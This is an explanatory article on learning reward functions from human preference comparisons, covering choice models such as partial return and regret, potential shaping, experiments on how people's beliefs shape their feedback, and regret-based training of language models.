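# Human beliefs, biases and limited planning in learning rewards from preference comparisons

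## How does a machine learn a reward from choices between two clips?

Reward learning from preference comparisons gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one, then repeats this with many more pairs. An algorithm searches for a scoring rule that would explain the choices, and the machine trains to score well under that rule. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can describe or demonstrate it. The difficulty is that people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want.

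Suppose a person wants a robot to deliver a parcel across a river. The robot can take a short bridge or a longer route by road. The person wrongly believes that the bridge is slippery and the robot may slide off. The person compares two clips, each a finite stretch of the robot's states and actions. One shows the robot turning onto the bridge, and the other shows it setting off along the road. The person picks the road. This choice has two possible explanations, which call for opposite behaviour. The person may dislike having robots on the bridge, in which case the robot should stay off it. Or the person may care only about getting the parcel there soon and be mistaken about the surface, in which case the robot should take the bridge.

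### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making decisions step by step. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether it still holds the parcel. An *action* is what the robot does next. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The person imagines that driving forward on the bridge often leads into the water, when it actually leads to the far bank. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step and is supposed to express the goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected total reward. Many formulations also include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards.

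The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under a given policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$, and the *advantage* of that action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. Values and advantages depend on the dynamics as well as the reward, so a person can have the right goal in mind and still get the values wrong, as the person who fears the bridge does.

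### The standard choice model

To learn from a choice, the machine needs a *choice model*, a formula for the probability that a person picks one clip over another. The usual one starts from the *partial return* of a clip $c$, written $G(c)$, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. It then applies a rule for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{G(c_1)}}{e^{G(c_1)} + e^{G(c_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(c_1) - G(c_2))}}$$

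The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the gap between two players' points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that economists know it as the binary logit model.

Suppose a candidate reward function gives one point for each coin a game character picks up. The character picks up three coins in the first clip and two in the second. The rewards differ by 1, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that a person who wants coins will choose the first clip. It predicts that they will choose the second clip about 27% of the time.

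Learning runs the formula backwards. The algorithm starts with some candidate reward $\hat r$, nowadays usually a neural network, and computes how probable each recorded choice would be if $\hat r$ were the person's reward. It then adjusts the network to make the whole record as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{\text{recorded choices}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \hat r)$$

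A pick of the three-coin clip adds $\log 0.73$, about −0.31, to the log-likelihood. A pick of the two-coin clip adds −1.31, and enough of these picks will push the algorithm towards a reward in which coins are worth less or something else in the two-coin clip is worth more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the objective as under-specified until someone supplies the choice model. The same choices can yield different rewards under different choice models.

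### How reliable is the chooser?

The model describes a person who is *noisily rational*, that is, who picks the better-scored clip more often and makes random errors the rest of the time. One number, the *rationality coefficient* $\beta$, sets the size of those errors. It multiplies the difference in scores:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(c_1) - G(c_2))}}$$

With $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random, picking each clip half the time. They pick the three-coin clip 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 88% with $\beta = 2$, and the choice approaches certainty as $\beta$ grows. Some authors call $\beta$ the "inverse temperature", a term from physics.

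Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the formula as doubling every reward. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person who cares a little about coins from a careless one who cares a lot. For this reason, Knox and colleagues mostly leave $\beta$ out of their formulas, and fixing it at 1 is a common convention. This does no harm with a single person and a single goal, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the best policy.

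A single coefficient implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two clips widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted this because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%. In the coin example, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71. The adjustment is a sensible way to account for inattention, but it treats every extra error as random.

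### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Scaling is a harmless change to a reward. There is a less obvious one, and it matters a good deal for what follows. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and call it a potential. *Potential shaping* adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state the step leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

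A designer might give high potential to places near the customer's door, so that the robot gets extra reward as it approaches. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no such addition changes which policies are optimal. The added terms cancel along a path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the total over a path of $T$ steps by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the first and last states. If the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then the last state's term vanishes. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect the starting state.

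The theorem holds for every potential, even a badly chosen one, and for all dynamics. A converse also holds, under conditions stated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When nothing else is known about the environment, potential shaping is the only way of adding to the reward for each transition that is certain to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward and shifting it by a constant.

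Clips, however, are finite, so adding a potential can change the predicted choice between them. If the two coin clips begin in the same state and $\gamma$ is 1, adding a potential that is two points higher where the second clip ends than where the first one ends changes the totals from 3 and 2 to the equivalent of 3 and 4. The predicted probability of choosing the first clip falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The two reward functions have the same optimal long-run behaviour but give opposite predictions about this choice. So if a person cares about where a clip ends as well as what happens in it, the learned reward can include a term that looks like a potential. Whether people do judge clips this way, and which score would describe their judgments better than partial return, are empirical questions.

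### From Atari to language models

Before 2017, researchers had learned rewards from comparisons mostly in small problems with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, and they hid the true score from the learner. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and trained on the current reward estimate. The system selected pairs of one- to two-second clips on which the predictions of several reward networks differed, and sent them to a person to compare. It also refitted the reward networks to the comparisons collected so far. Contractors did most of the judging after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

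With 700 comparisons, the learner performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the learner never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had an existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

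In the robotics experiments, a learner given 1,400 comparisons surprised the team by doing slightly better than one trained on the true reward. The team suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because the procedure gave positive reward to behaviour "typically followed by high reward". *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) takes this as a sign that people look beyond the end of a clip when they choose. The result is not evidence for this, because the comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward inside it, regardless of what would follow. If the learned reward did credit behaviour that leads to success, the fitting must have produced that by itself. This is quite possible when the likelihood depends only on the total for each clip, since the algorithm is then free to spread credit over the steps.

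Better evidence about people comes from Enduro, a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals. Christiano and colleagues report that human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The learner trained on their choices beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. The labellers' choices look like anticipation, but the evidence is a single training run with human labels and the researchers' interpretation of what the labellers were doing.

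Preference comparisons are now a large part of training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes them as one component of "post-training", which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. A person, or increasingly another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these marks with the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but, as Rawat shows, keeps the logistic formula.

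In this setting, the clip is usually a whole answer, and the standard set-up has no dynamics, only one prompt, one answer and one score. The judge therefore has much less to guess about what happens next. But when the answer is one turn in a long conversation, or one step in a task that an agent carries out over hours, the judge has to imagine the rest of the conversation or task.

### What the formula leaves out

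The standard model assumes that a person adds up the rewards in each clip and chooses the clip with the higher total, with occasional mistakes. It leaves out several things that affect real choices.

The bridge illustrates *believed dynamics*, the dynamics as the person imagines them. A related omission is what the person expects the machine itself to do next. Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip stops with a car that scrapes the wall and gets away. Partial return is higher for the first car because its crash has not happened yet. Most people would prefer the second, but somebody who trusted the first driver to brake in time might not, and the clip doesn't show whether the driver would have braked.

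People also form beliefs about events they cannot see. A camera may show the robot handing over the parcel but not that the parcel is broken, so the person guesses its condition. People also think only a limited number of steps ahead. A detour that leads to a better result after twenty steps looks like a waste of time to someone who considers only the next five.

Lambert lists several biases in language-model data that have nothing to do with the future, including a preference for long answers, a tendency to judge an answer by its opening, and sycophancy, the preference for answers that flatter or agree with the reader. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that existing methods assume one fixed reward function, even though a person's evaluations change over time with their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences.

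The rationality coefficient $\beta$ cannot account for these choices, even though it is there to allow for mistakes. For any positive $\beta$, the model gives the better-scored clip a probability above one half. Under a reward that depends only on prompt delivery, the clip of the robot turning onto the bridge scores at least as well as the clip of the road, so the model predicts that the person will pick the bridge at least half the time. The person picks the road nearly every time. Since no positive value of $\beta$ makes the prediction match the choices, the algorithm changes the reward instead and learns one that penalizes bridges. More comparisons of the same sort only make it more confident in that reward. This is a case of *misspecification*, learning with a choice model that does not match how the person chooses.

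The two main responses are to learn a surrogate reward or to use joint inference. A *surrogate reward* is a single function that reproduces the person's choices or expectations by blending goals with beliefs and planning. It gives steps onto the bridge a low score without representing the reason. This approach is simple because ordinary reinforcement learning can use the result directly. *Joint inference* estimates the reward and the person's beliefs or biases as separate unknowns from the same data. It can therefore represent the possibility that the person wants the parcel quickly and thinks the bridge is slippery. But it requires a model of how beliefs turn into choices and some way to distinguish this explanation from others, which a preference for the road over the bridge does not provide.

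## What are people judging when they compare unfinished behaviour?

A clip usually ends before the outcome is shown. For example, it might show a robot turning onto a bridge but stop before the robot crosses. Someone comparing this clip with another might consider only what happened on screen. They might also consider how good a position the robot has reached, or what they expect this particular robot to do next. Researchers have turned each possibility into a score for the choice model.

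### Three ways to score a clip

All three keep the logistic formula and differ only in the score $f(c)$ that goes into it. In the standard model, $f$ is partial return. For a clip of $T$ steps with reward $r_t$ at step $t$,

$$f_{\text{return}}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Knox and colleagues proposed scoring the decisions in the clip instead. At each step they take the advantage of the action, computed as if the machine will behave optimally from then on, and they add these up:

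$$f_{\text{advantage}}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) \right]$$

The asterisks mark values under an optimal policy. No term can be positive, so a clip without mistakes scores zero and every mistake lowers the score. The sum is the *cumulative advantage*. Its negative is *regret*, and most papers call this the regret model.

The formula becomes simpler when every action has one certain result. In that case $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, and what remains is

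$$f_{\text{advantage}}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

A segment's cumulative advantage is its partial return plus the change in $V^*$, the best return the machine can expect from a state, between the first state and the last. Potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential turns partial return into this same quantity. Suppose a van starts five steps from its goal and loses one point with each step. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But $V^*$ rises from −5 to −3 when the van moves towards the goal and falls from −5 to −7 when it moves away. The cumulative advantages are therefore 0 and −4, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the steps towards the goal is about 0.98.

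Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question the assumption of optimal behaviour afterwards. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A person who has watched a car drift across its lane may not expect perfect driving from it later. They replace the optimal policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the person imagines the machine will follow after training:

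$$f_{\text{belief}}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi_b}(s_t) \right]$$

Terms in this sum can be positive, because a clip may show the machine doing better than the person expected. Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* is closely related. It is the partial return plus the person's estimate of the reward still to come after the clip ends.

The three scores can give three different answers about the same pair of clips. In the example of the robot at the river, suppose each clip shows a single step that loses one point. Prompt delivery over the bridge earns 5 points, late delivery by road earns 3, and ending up in the water loses 5. The person expects the robot to take the road if left to itself, and thinks it steers so badly that it would drive off the bridge in three out of ten attempts to cross. They therefore value the rest of the crossing at $0.7 \times 5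 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2$ points, one less than the rest of the road.

| Score | Bridge clip | Road clip | Predicted chance of picking the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative advantage, optimal policy | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Cumulative advantage, imagined policy | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The last prediction depends heavily on how often the person expects an accident. It passes 0.50 at one time in five, and a more trusting person would usually pick the bridge. The arithmetic is the same if the person trusts the steering but thinks the surface is slippery, though the values then come from believed dynamics instead of an imagined policy.

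### The case for scoring decisions

Knox and colleagues claim that a learner could infer more from choices based on cumulative advantage, and that cumulative advantage describes people better. The first claim is mathematical and concerns imaginary people who follow one score exactly and answer an unlimited number of questions.

A gamble with even odds, where losing costs 10, is better on average than a safe option worth nothing if winning pays 11, but worse if winning pays 9. A person who compares clips of these options by partial return, and never makes an error, ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so their choices never reveal whether one should gamble. A person who goes by cumulative advantage prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.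 *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) says that partial return always measures outcomes, while regret can also reflect decisions.

Random errors would solve partial return's problem in the gambling example, because under the logistic formula their frequency shows how large the differences between rewards are. But the learner would then rely on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula specifies. Errors do not help with a second problem, that adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of all clips of equal length by the same amount, so choices between them stay the same. Yet the best policy can change completely. The van should hurry to its goal if it loses a point at each step, but never arrive if it gains one. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where partial return performed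 very badly until they found a workaround. They also identify a third problem, that clips of one step carry no information about how much the person discounts the future.

Cumulative advantage has none of these gaps. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices over all pairs of clips of a given length determine the set of optimal policies. Only clips made up entirely of optimal actions reach the highest possible score, zero, so the top-ranked clips show the optimal actions in every state.

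That guarantee holds only for a person who knows the optimal actions. If the person is wrong about the bridge, the top-ranked clips contain the actions they *believe* are optimal, and the learner infers a reward under which the robot should take the road. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will recognise good decisions less reliably where they have less expertise. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a choice model that lies between partial return and regret, on the grounds that viewers can extrapolate from a clip to later states and actions without meeting all the assumptions of the regret model.

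Cumulative advantage is also harder to compute than partial return. It needs $V^*$, which depends on the reward that the algorithm is trying to learn, so in principle the algorithm must solve the whole planning problem again each time it adjusts that reward. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ instead. For their main task, they prepared 70 policies in advance and calculated how many coins, roadblocks and other features each policy would meet on average. They then estimated the optimal value for any candidate reward by taking the highest total among those policies. This works in a small grid with six features, but finding a suitable set of policies for a complex task is much harder, so the simplicity of partial return remains a good practical argument for it.

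### Which score predicts real choices?

To test the claim about people, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of game money and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. After playing the game, the workers compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The team discarded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

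The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compute each score exactly and check how well it predicted the answers. They measured the average *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the recorded answer. A model that always gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and cumulative advantage 0.57, which correspond roughly to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.56, respectively, for the recorded answer. Neither score predicted people's answers well, but the test was hard because the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores favour different clips.

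More direct evidence that people looked past the end of the clip comes from sets of pairs with the same difference in partial return. Partial return alone predicts the same split throughout each set, but people's answers still varied with how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

It is less clear that cumulative advantage is the right replacement for partial return. The team also fitted a model with separate weights for the value of the first state, the reward inside the clip and the value of the last state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and cumulative advantage to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights, after rescaling, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People therefore weighted the value of the van's last state almost as heavily as the reward they had seen, but gave the value of its first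 state only about half the weight that cumulative advantage requires. This difference doesn't matter when both clips begin in the same state, because the starting value cancels. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any model's fit.

Cumulative advantage, the better description, also produced better rewards when data were scarce. The team divided the answers into small training sets and learned a reward from each. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, cumulative advantage led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 answers or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. The data favoured partial return, because the team had collected a second batch of clip pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the rewards learned with partial return produced worse driving than choosing actions at random.

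Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery game and again found that people without special training chose more in line with regret than with partial return. The repetition is useful but not independent, since all four authors had worked on the first study. They also point out that every move in that study had only one possible result. Under that condition, scoring decisions by regret is the same as scoring the change in expected return, a measure that includes any good or bad luck inside the clip. The original data therefore cannot show whether people reward a good decision that turns out badly.

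To separate the two, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. They asked one group which path "reflects better decision-making", a second which path they would prefer to start with, and a third which path they preferred. Each group had only ten people. Neither of the first two questions moved answers significantly towards the score it was meant to encourage. The second was meant to draw attention to outcomes, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

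Wording did matter in the version without tunnels. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return, with nine people per group. So the best score for a data set may depend partly on what the designer asked. If a company asks its labellers for "the better clip", each of them has to decide whether that means the better outcome, decision or prospects.

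In all these experiments, the researchers taught people the true rewards and rules of movement before asking for comparisons. That is the right way to find out which score people use, but it also removes most of the mistaken beliefs that led to the wrong reward in the bridge example. Studying those mistaken beliefs requires an experiment that gives different people different beliefs.

### Changing what people believe about the ground

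In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but the trial varied how likely they believed it was that a step beside a hole would end in the hole.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to a grassy or an icy landscape. After measuring people's initial beliefs and how they planned a route themselves, they randomly assigned each person one of two texts. One told people to relax, because the ground was stable and cliff edges were completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then looked at a route along the edge and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on it. They never saw Elfie walk a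 route, so they couldn't check the text against what happened.

People then played three games in random order. In the comparison game, they chose between two routes. In the correction game, they changed a planned route by dragging points on it. In the intervention game, they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again from there. The researchers scored the resulting routes by how closely they resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than the best routes for stable ground.

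The analysis splits the text's effect on feedback into two parts. In the *indirect effect*, the text changes how risky people believe the edge is, which changes their feedback. The *direct effect* is any influence of the text that the risk rating does not capture. The indirect effect is the text's effect on perceived risk multiplied by perceived risk's effect on feedback. On grass, the reassuring text lowered perceived risk by 1.326 standard deviations compared with the warning, and each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with a change of 0.448 standard deviations in the feedback. On ice, the figures were 0.918 and 0.356.

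| Landscape | Indirect effect through belief (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that people who read the reassuring text favoured routes closer to the edge. Both intervals exclude zero. The trial gives no firm evidence that the indirect effect depended on the landscape. The estimate is larger on grass, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102.

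Shaheen and colleagues also found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions, either in the link from belief to feedback or in the direct effect. If this holds up, a designer cannot avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. However, a trial of this size, with the sample split between two landscapes, could have missed moderate differences.

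Partial return cannot explain these results if it counts only what the map shows. A route has the same length and passes the same holes whichever text a person has read, so under partial return both groups should have judged it alike. They judged it differently, presumably because they imagined different things happening to Elfie on the way. The trial does not show whether they scored those imagined events by cumulative advantage, bootstrapped return or something else.

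The mediation was only partial, because the direct effects were also significant. The two columns add up to the text's total effect, and belief about slipping accounts for a little over half of that total on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the remainder may be compliance. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but "BE CAREFUL!" is close to an instruction, and a student who wants to be helpful could draw a cautious route without believing anything about friction. Some of the remainder may also be belief that the measurement missed, since a single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone expects along a whole route. Shaheen and colleagues mention another possibility, that planning a dangerous route takes more effort.

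The indirect effect should also be treated with caution because the researchers randomised the texts and the landscapes but could only measure the beliefs. Naturally cautious people might both rate slipping as likely and keep away from edges, which would link the two even if neither caused the other. The analysis adjusts for each person's initial beliefs and route, which should reduce this problem but not remove it. The best-supported finding is therefore that different information about the ground, assigned at random, produced different feedback about the same goal.

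The sample and the setting also limit how far the result generalises. Nearly all the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates, and the average age was 20. There is no obvious reason why students would differ from other people in avoiding places where they expect to fall, so the extreme wording of the texts is the greater concern. Real misunderstandings are seldom as stark as the contrast between completely safe and extremely slippery. The trial shows that beliefs can change feedback considerably, but not how much they do so in ordinary labelling, where people's errors are smaller and nobody has emphasised the issue to them.

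### Changing what people believe about the driver

People also imagine what policy the machine will follow, and Dandekar and colleagues tested this belief with short videos from a driving simulator. They randomly divided participants into three groups. One group first watched the car obey the law, avoid obstacles and successfully overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group watched no video.

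Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two cars in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time. One car drove more cautiously, and the other drove faster in a way that could end badly if done imperfectly. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow driver before a bridge and the other stayed behind. Nothing went wrong in either clip. A person who expected the car to swerve had a much stronger reason to object to overtaking than a person who expected it to drive well.

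Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed a few of these to leave three equal groups of 46. They averaged each person's answers and found a significant difference among the groups (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The size of this difference, measured by *Cliff's delta*, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues class as a small effect. It means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash leaned further towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse.

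Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for those who had seen the crash and p = 0.847 for those who had seen good driving). It is therefore unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or each video had a small effect. The control group matters most for practice, because ordinary labellers usually start work without watching a video chosen to impress or alarm them. The study shows that two opposite experiences can lead people to different judgments, but not that either experience changes those judgments much from what they would otherwise have been.

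A more serious weakness is that the researchers kept only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. Their reason is sensible: in their experience, low confidence on online platforms often means someone is rushing or has lost interest. But people reported their confidence after watching the videos, which could have affected it. For example, someone who has just seen a crash may become very sure about the cautious clips and unsure about the rest. The filter would then keep different kinds of answers in different groups, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison. Dandekar and colleagues describe their statistical tests as conservative, but conservative tests do not correct for uneven selection.

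It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. The researchers asked people who had seen a video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4, a language model, rate the replies for safety concerns. Replies from those who had seen the crash received lower ratings. This is consistent with a change in belief, but the replies may partly describe the video people had just watched. The crash could also make accidents more vivid and lead people to care more about safety in general, without changing what they expect of this car. In the belief-based formula, a change in expectations would affect $\pi_b$, while a change in how much people care about safety would affect the reward. Unlike Shaheen and colleagues, the team did not estimate how much of the change in judgments was due to changes in measured belief.

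The study still adds to the trial with the elf. It used realistic driving instead of a grid, and it changed people's expectations by showing them behaviour instead of telling them what to think, which makes simple compliance less likely. Together, the experiments give good evidence that people judge more than what a clip contains and that outside information can change the result. The evidence for any one formula is much weaker, because only Knox and colleagues and their successors compared formulas directly, using people who had just learned the true rules.

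### Unfinished reasoning in language models

The three scores often make the same prediction in language-model training. Knox and colleagues show that cumulative advantage reduces to partial return when two clips start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, but two halves of a proof do not.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge partial reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. A promising line of argument may have earned no reward yet and still look better than one heading for a dead end. Someone who expects the writer to get the remaining steps wrong might reverse that judgment.

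Their method, RePO, gives each reasoning step a regret score. For the text so far $q$ and the next step $o$, the regret is

$$V^{*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q,o)$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the text. The first term is the value of continuing in the best possible way. The second is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing as the original writer would. This resembles the belief-based score in allowing for an imperfect continuation. The difference is that $\mu$ is the actual writer, while $\pi_b$ is whatever the judge imagines. Kim and colleagues prove that the regret splits into two parts: the quantity that direct preference optimisation already uses, and a penalty for how far the writer's later steps stray from the optimal policy. A developer can therefore train with it in the same direct way.

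RePO performs well against direct preference optimisation. With a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, it scored 65.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 56.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, its length-adjusted win rate was 55.1%, compared with 32.9%. But KTO, a method that borrows its account of gains and losses from behavioural economics, scored higher than the main version of RePO on all five mathematics benchmarks at that model size.

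Kim and colleagues also cut the final words, including the answer, from correct solutions and added examples that rank the complete solution above the truncated one. They reason that people too think less of a solution when they cannot see it finished. With the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model, these examples raised direct preference optimisation's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7%. RePO scored about 80% with or without them, which suggests that its formula already accounts for people's lower opinion of unfinished work.

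These results do not test how people judge unfinished text. The team built the general preference data synthetically, using answers from language models, and correctness determined which solution was preferred in the mathematics data. The results support regret as a training objective, but the claim that human labellers judge half-finished reasoning by regret still rests on general psychology and on experiments with vans, elves and cars.

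## Can beliefs and planning be folded into one surrogate reward?

People who judge an unfinished clip by its prospects have already done some of the planning, using their own beliefs about the world and the machine. Most learning algorithms ignore this. They assign a number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices, and the resulting function is a surrogate reward, even if nobody intended it. Some researchers build a surrogate deliberately, because a single function is much easier to learn than both a goal and a set of beliefs. Both kinds of surrogate can lead to good behaviour, but this depends largely on which of the person's beliefs are wrong.

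### Mistaking advantage for reward

Suppose people choose by cumulative advantage, but the algorithm models them as choosing by partial return. The algorithm fits a function of state and action whose sum over each clip makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since the choices follow the sum of advantages, the best fit is the advantage function, which the algorithm outputs as the reward. In the van example, the true reward is −1 everywhere, but the learned function gives 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away from it.

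A machine that trains on this function plans ahead with numbers that already include planning. This sounds like double counting, but the extra terms cancel. Let $\bar\pi$ be the *reference policy*, the one the person has in mind when judging what will follow. On average, the advantage of the action at step $t$ equals

$$r_t + \gamma V^{\bar\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\bar\pi}(s_t)$$

This is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value of each state under the reference policy as the potential, so over a whole path it changes the total only by the value of the starting state. For any policy $\pi$ and any starting state $s$, therefore,

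$$V^{\pi}_{A}(s) = V^{\pi}_{r}(s) - V^{\bar\pi}_{r}(s)$$

where the subscript shows which function serves as the reward, the advantage $A$ or the true reward $r$. The last term is the same whatever $\pi$ is, so advantage ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by Knox's team, showed that the best policies stay the same when the reference policy is optimal. Marklund and Van Roy prove the identity for every reference policy, on condition that the person's values and the machine's training use the same dynamics.

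The reference policy can therefore be bad. This is useful because, as Dandekar and colleagues argue, people may not expect the machine to behave well. For the robot at the river, with the point values used earlier, the bridge is really worth 4 points in total and the road 2. The table shows the rewards a learner would infer from three people who all want the same thing.

| What the person believes | Turning onto the bridge | Then driving straight across | Bridge total | Road total |
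|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| The robot steers badly and would drive off the bridge three times in ten | −1 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| The bridge is slippery, and even a good driver slides off three times in ten | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The person who expects bad steering marks the robot down for turning onto the bridge, then up by three points for driving straight, because that is better than they expected. The bridge comes out two points ahead, as it should. The person who believes the surface is slippery gives no such credit, because they expect any good driver to drive straight, and they think doing so still fails three times in ten. A robot that trains on this person's choices takes the road. As Marklund and Van Roy explain, it learns behaviour that would be best if the person's beliefs were true, but it has to act in the real world.

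So a single surrogate can absorb a false belief about the machine's policy but not one about the dynamics. Even for a false belief about the policy, the data must include clips of the crossing itself, or the learned function will lack the three points of credit. The robot must also plan with the learned function. If it took the best-scoring action at each moment, it would not turn onto the bridge.

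The cancellation also fails if people measure the robot against one policy and predict its future with another. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that regret properly means the gap between the best value anyone could achieve from a state and the value the policy behind the clip would achieve after the action. Kim and colleagues use the same mixed score for language models. Suppose the person who expects bad steering judges this way. Turning onto the bridge now scores −3, because the person expects 1 point from it when the best possible is 4. Driving straight scores 0, and taking the road scores −2. The road therefore comes out one point ahead, even though the person is right about the bridge and what they want has not changed.

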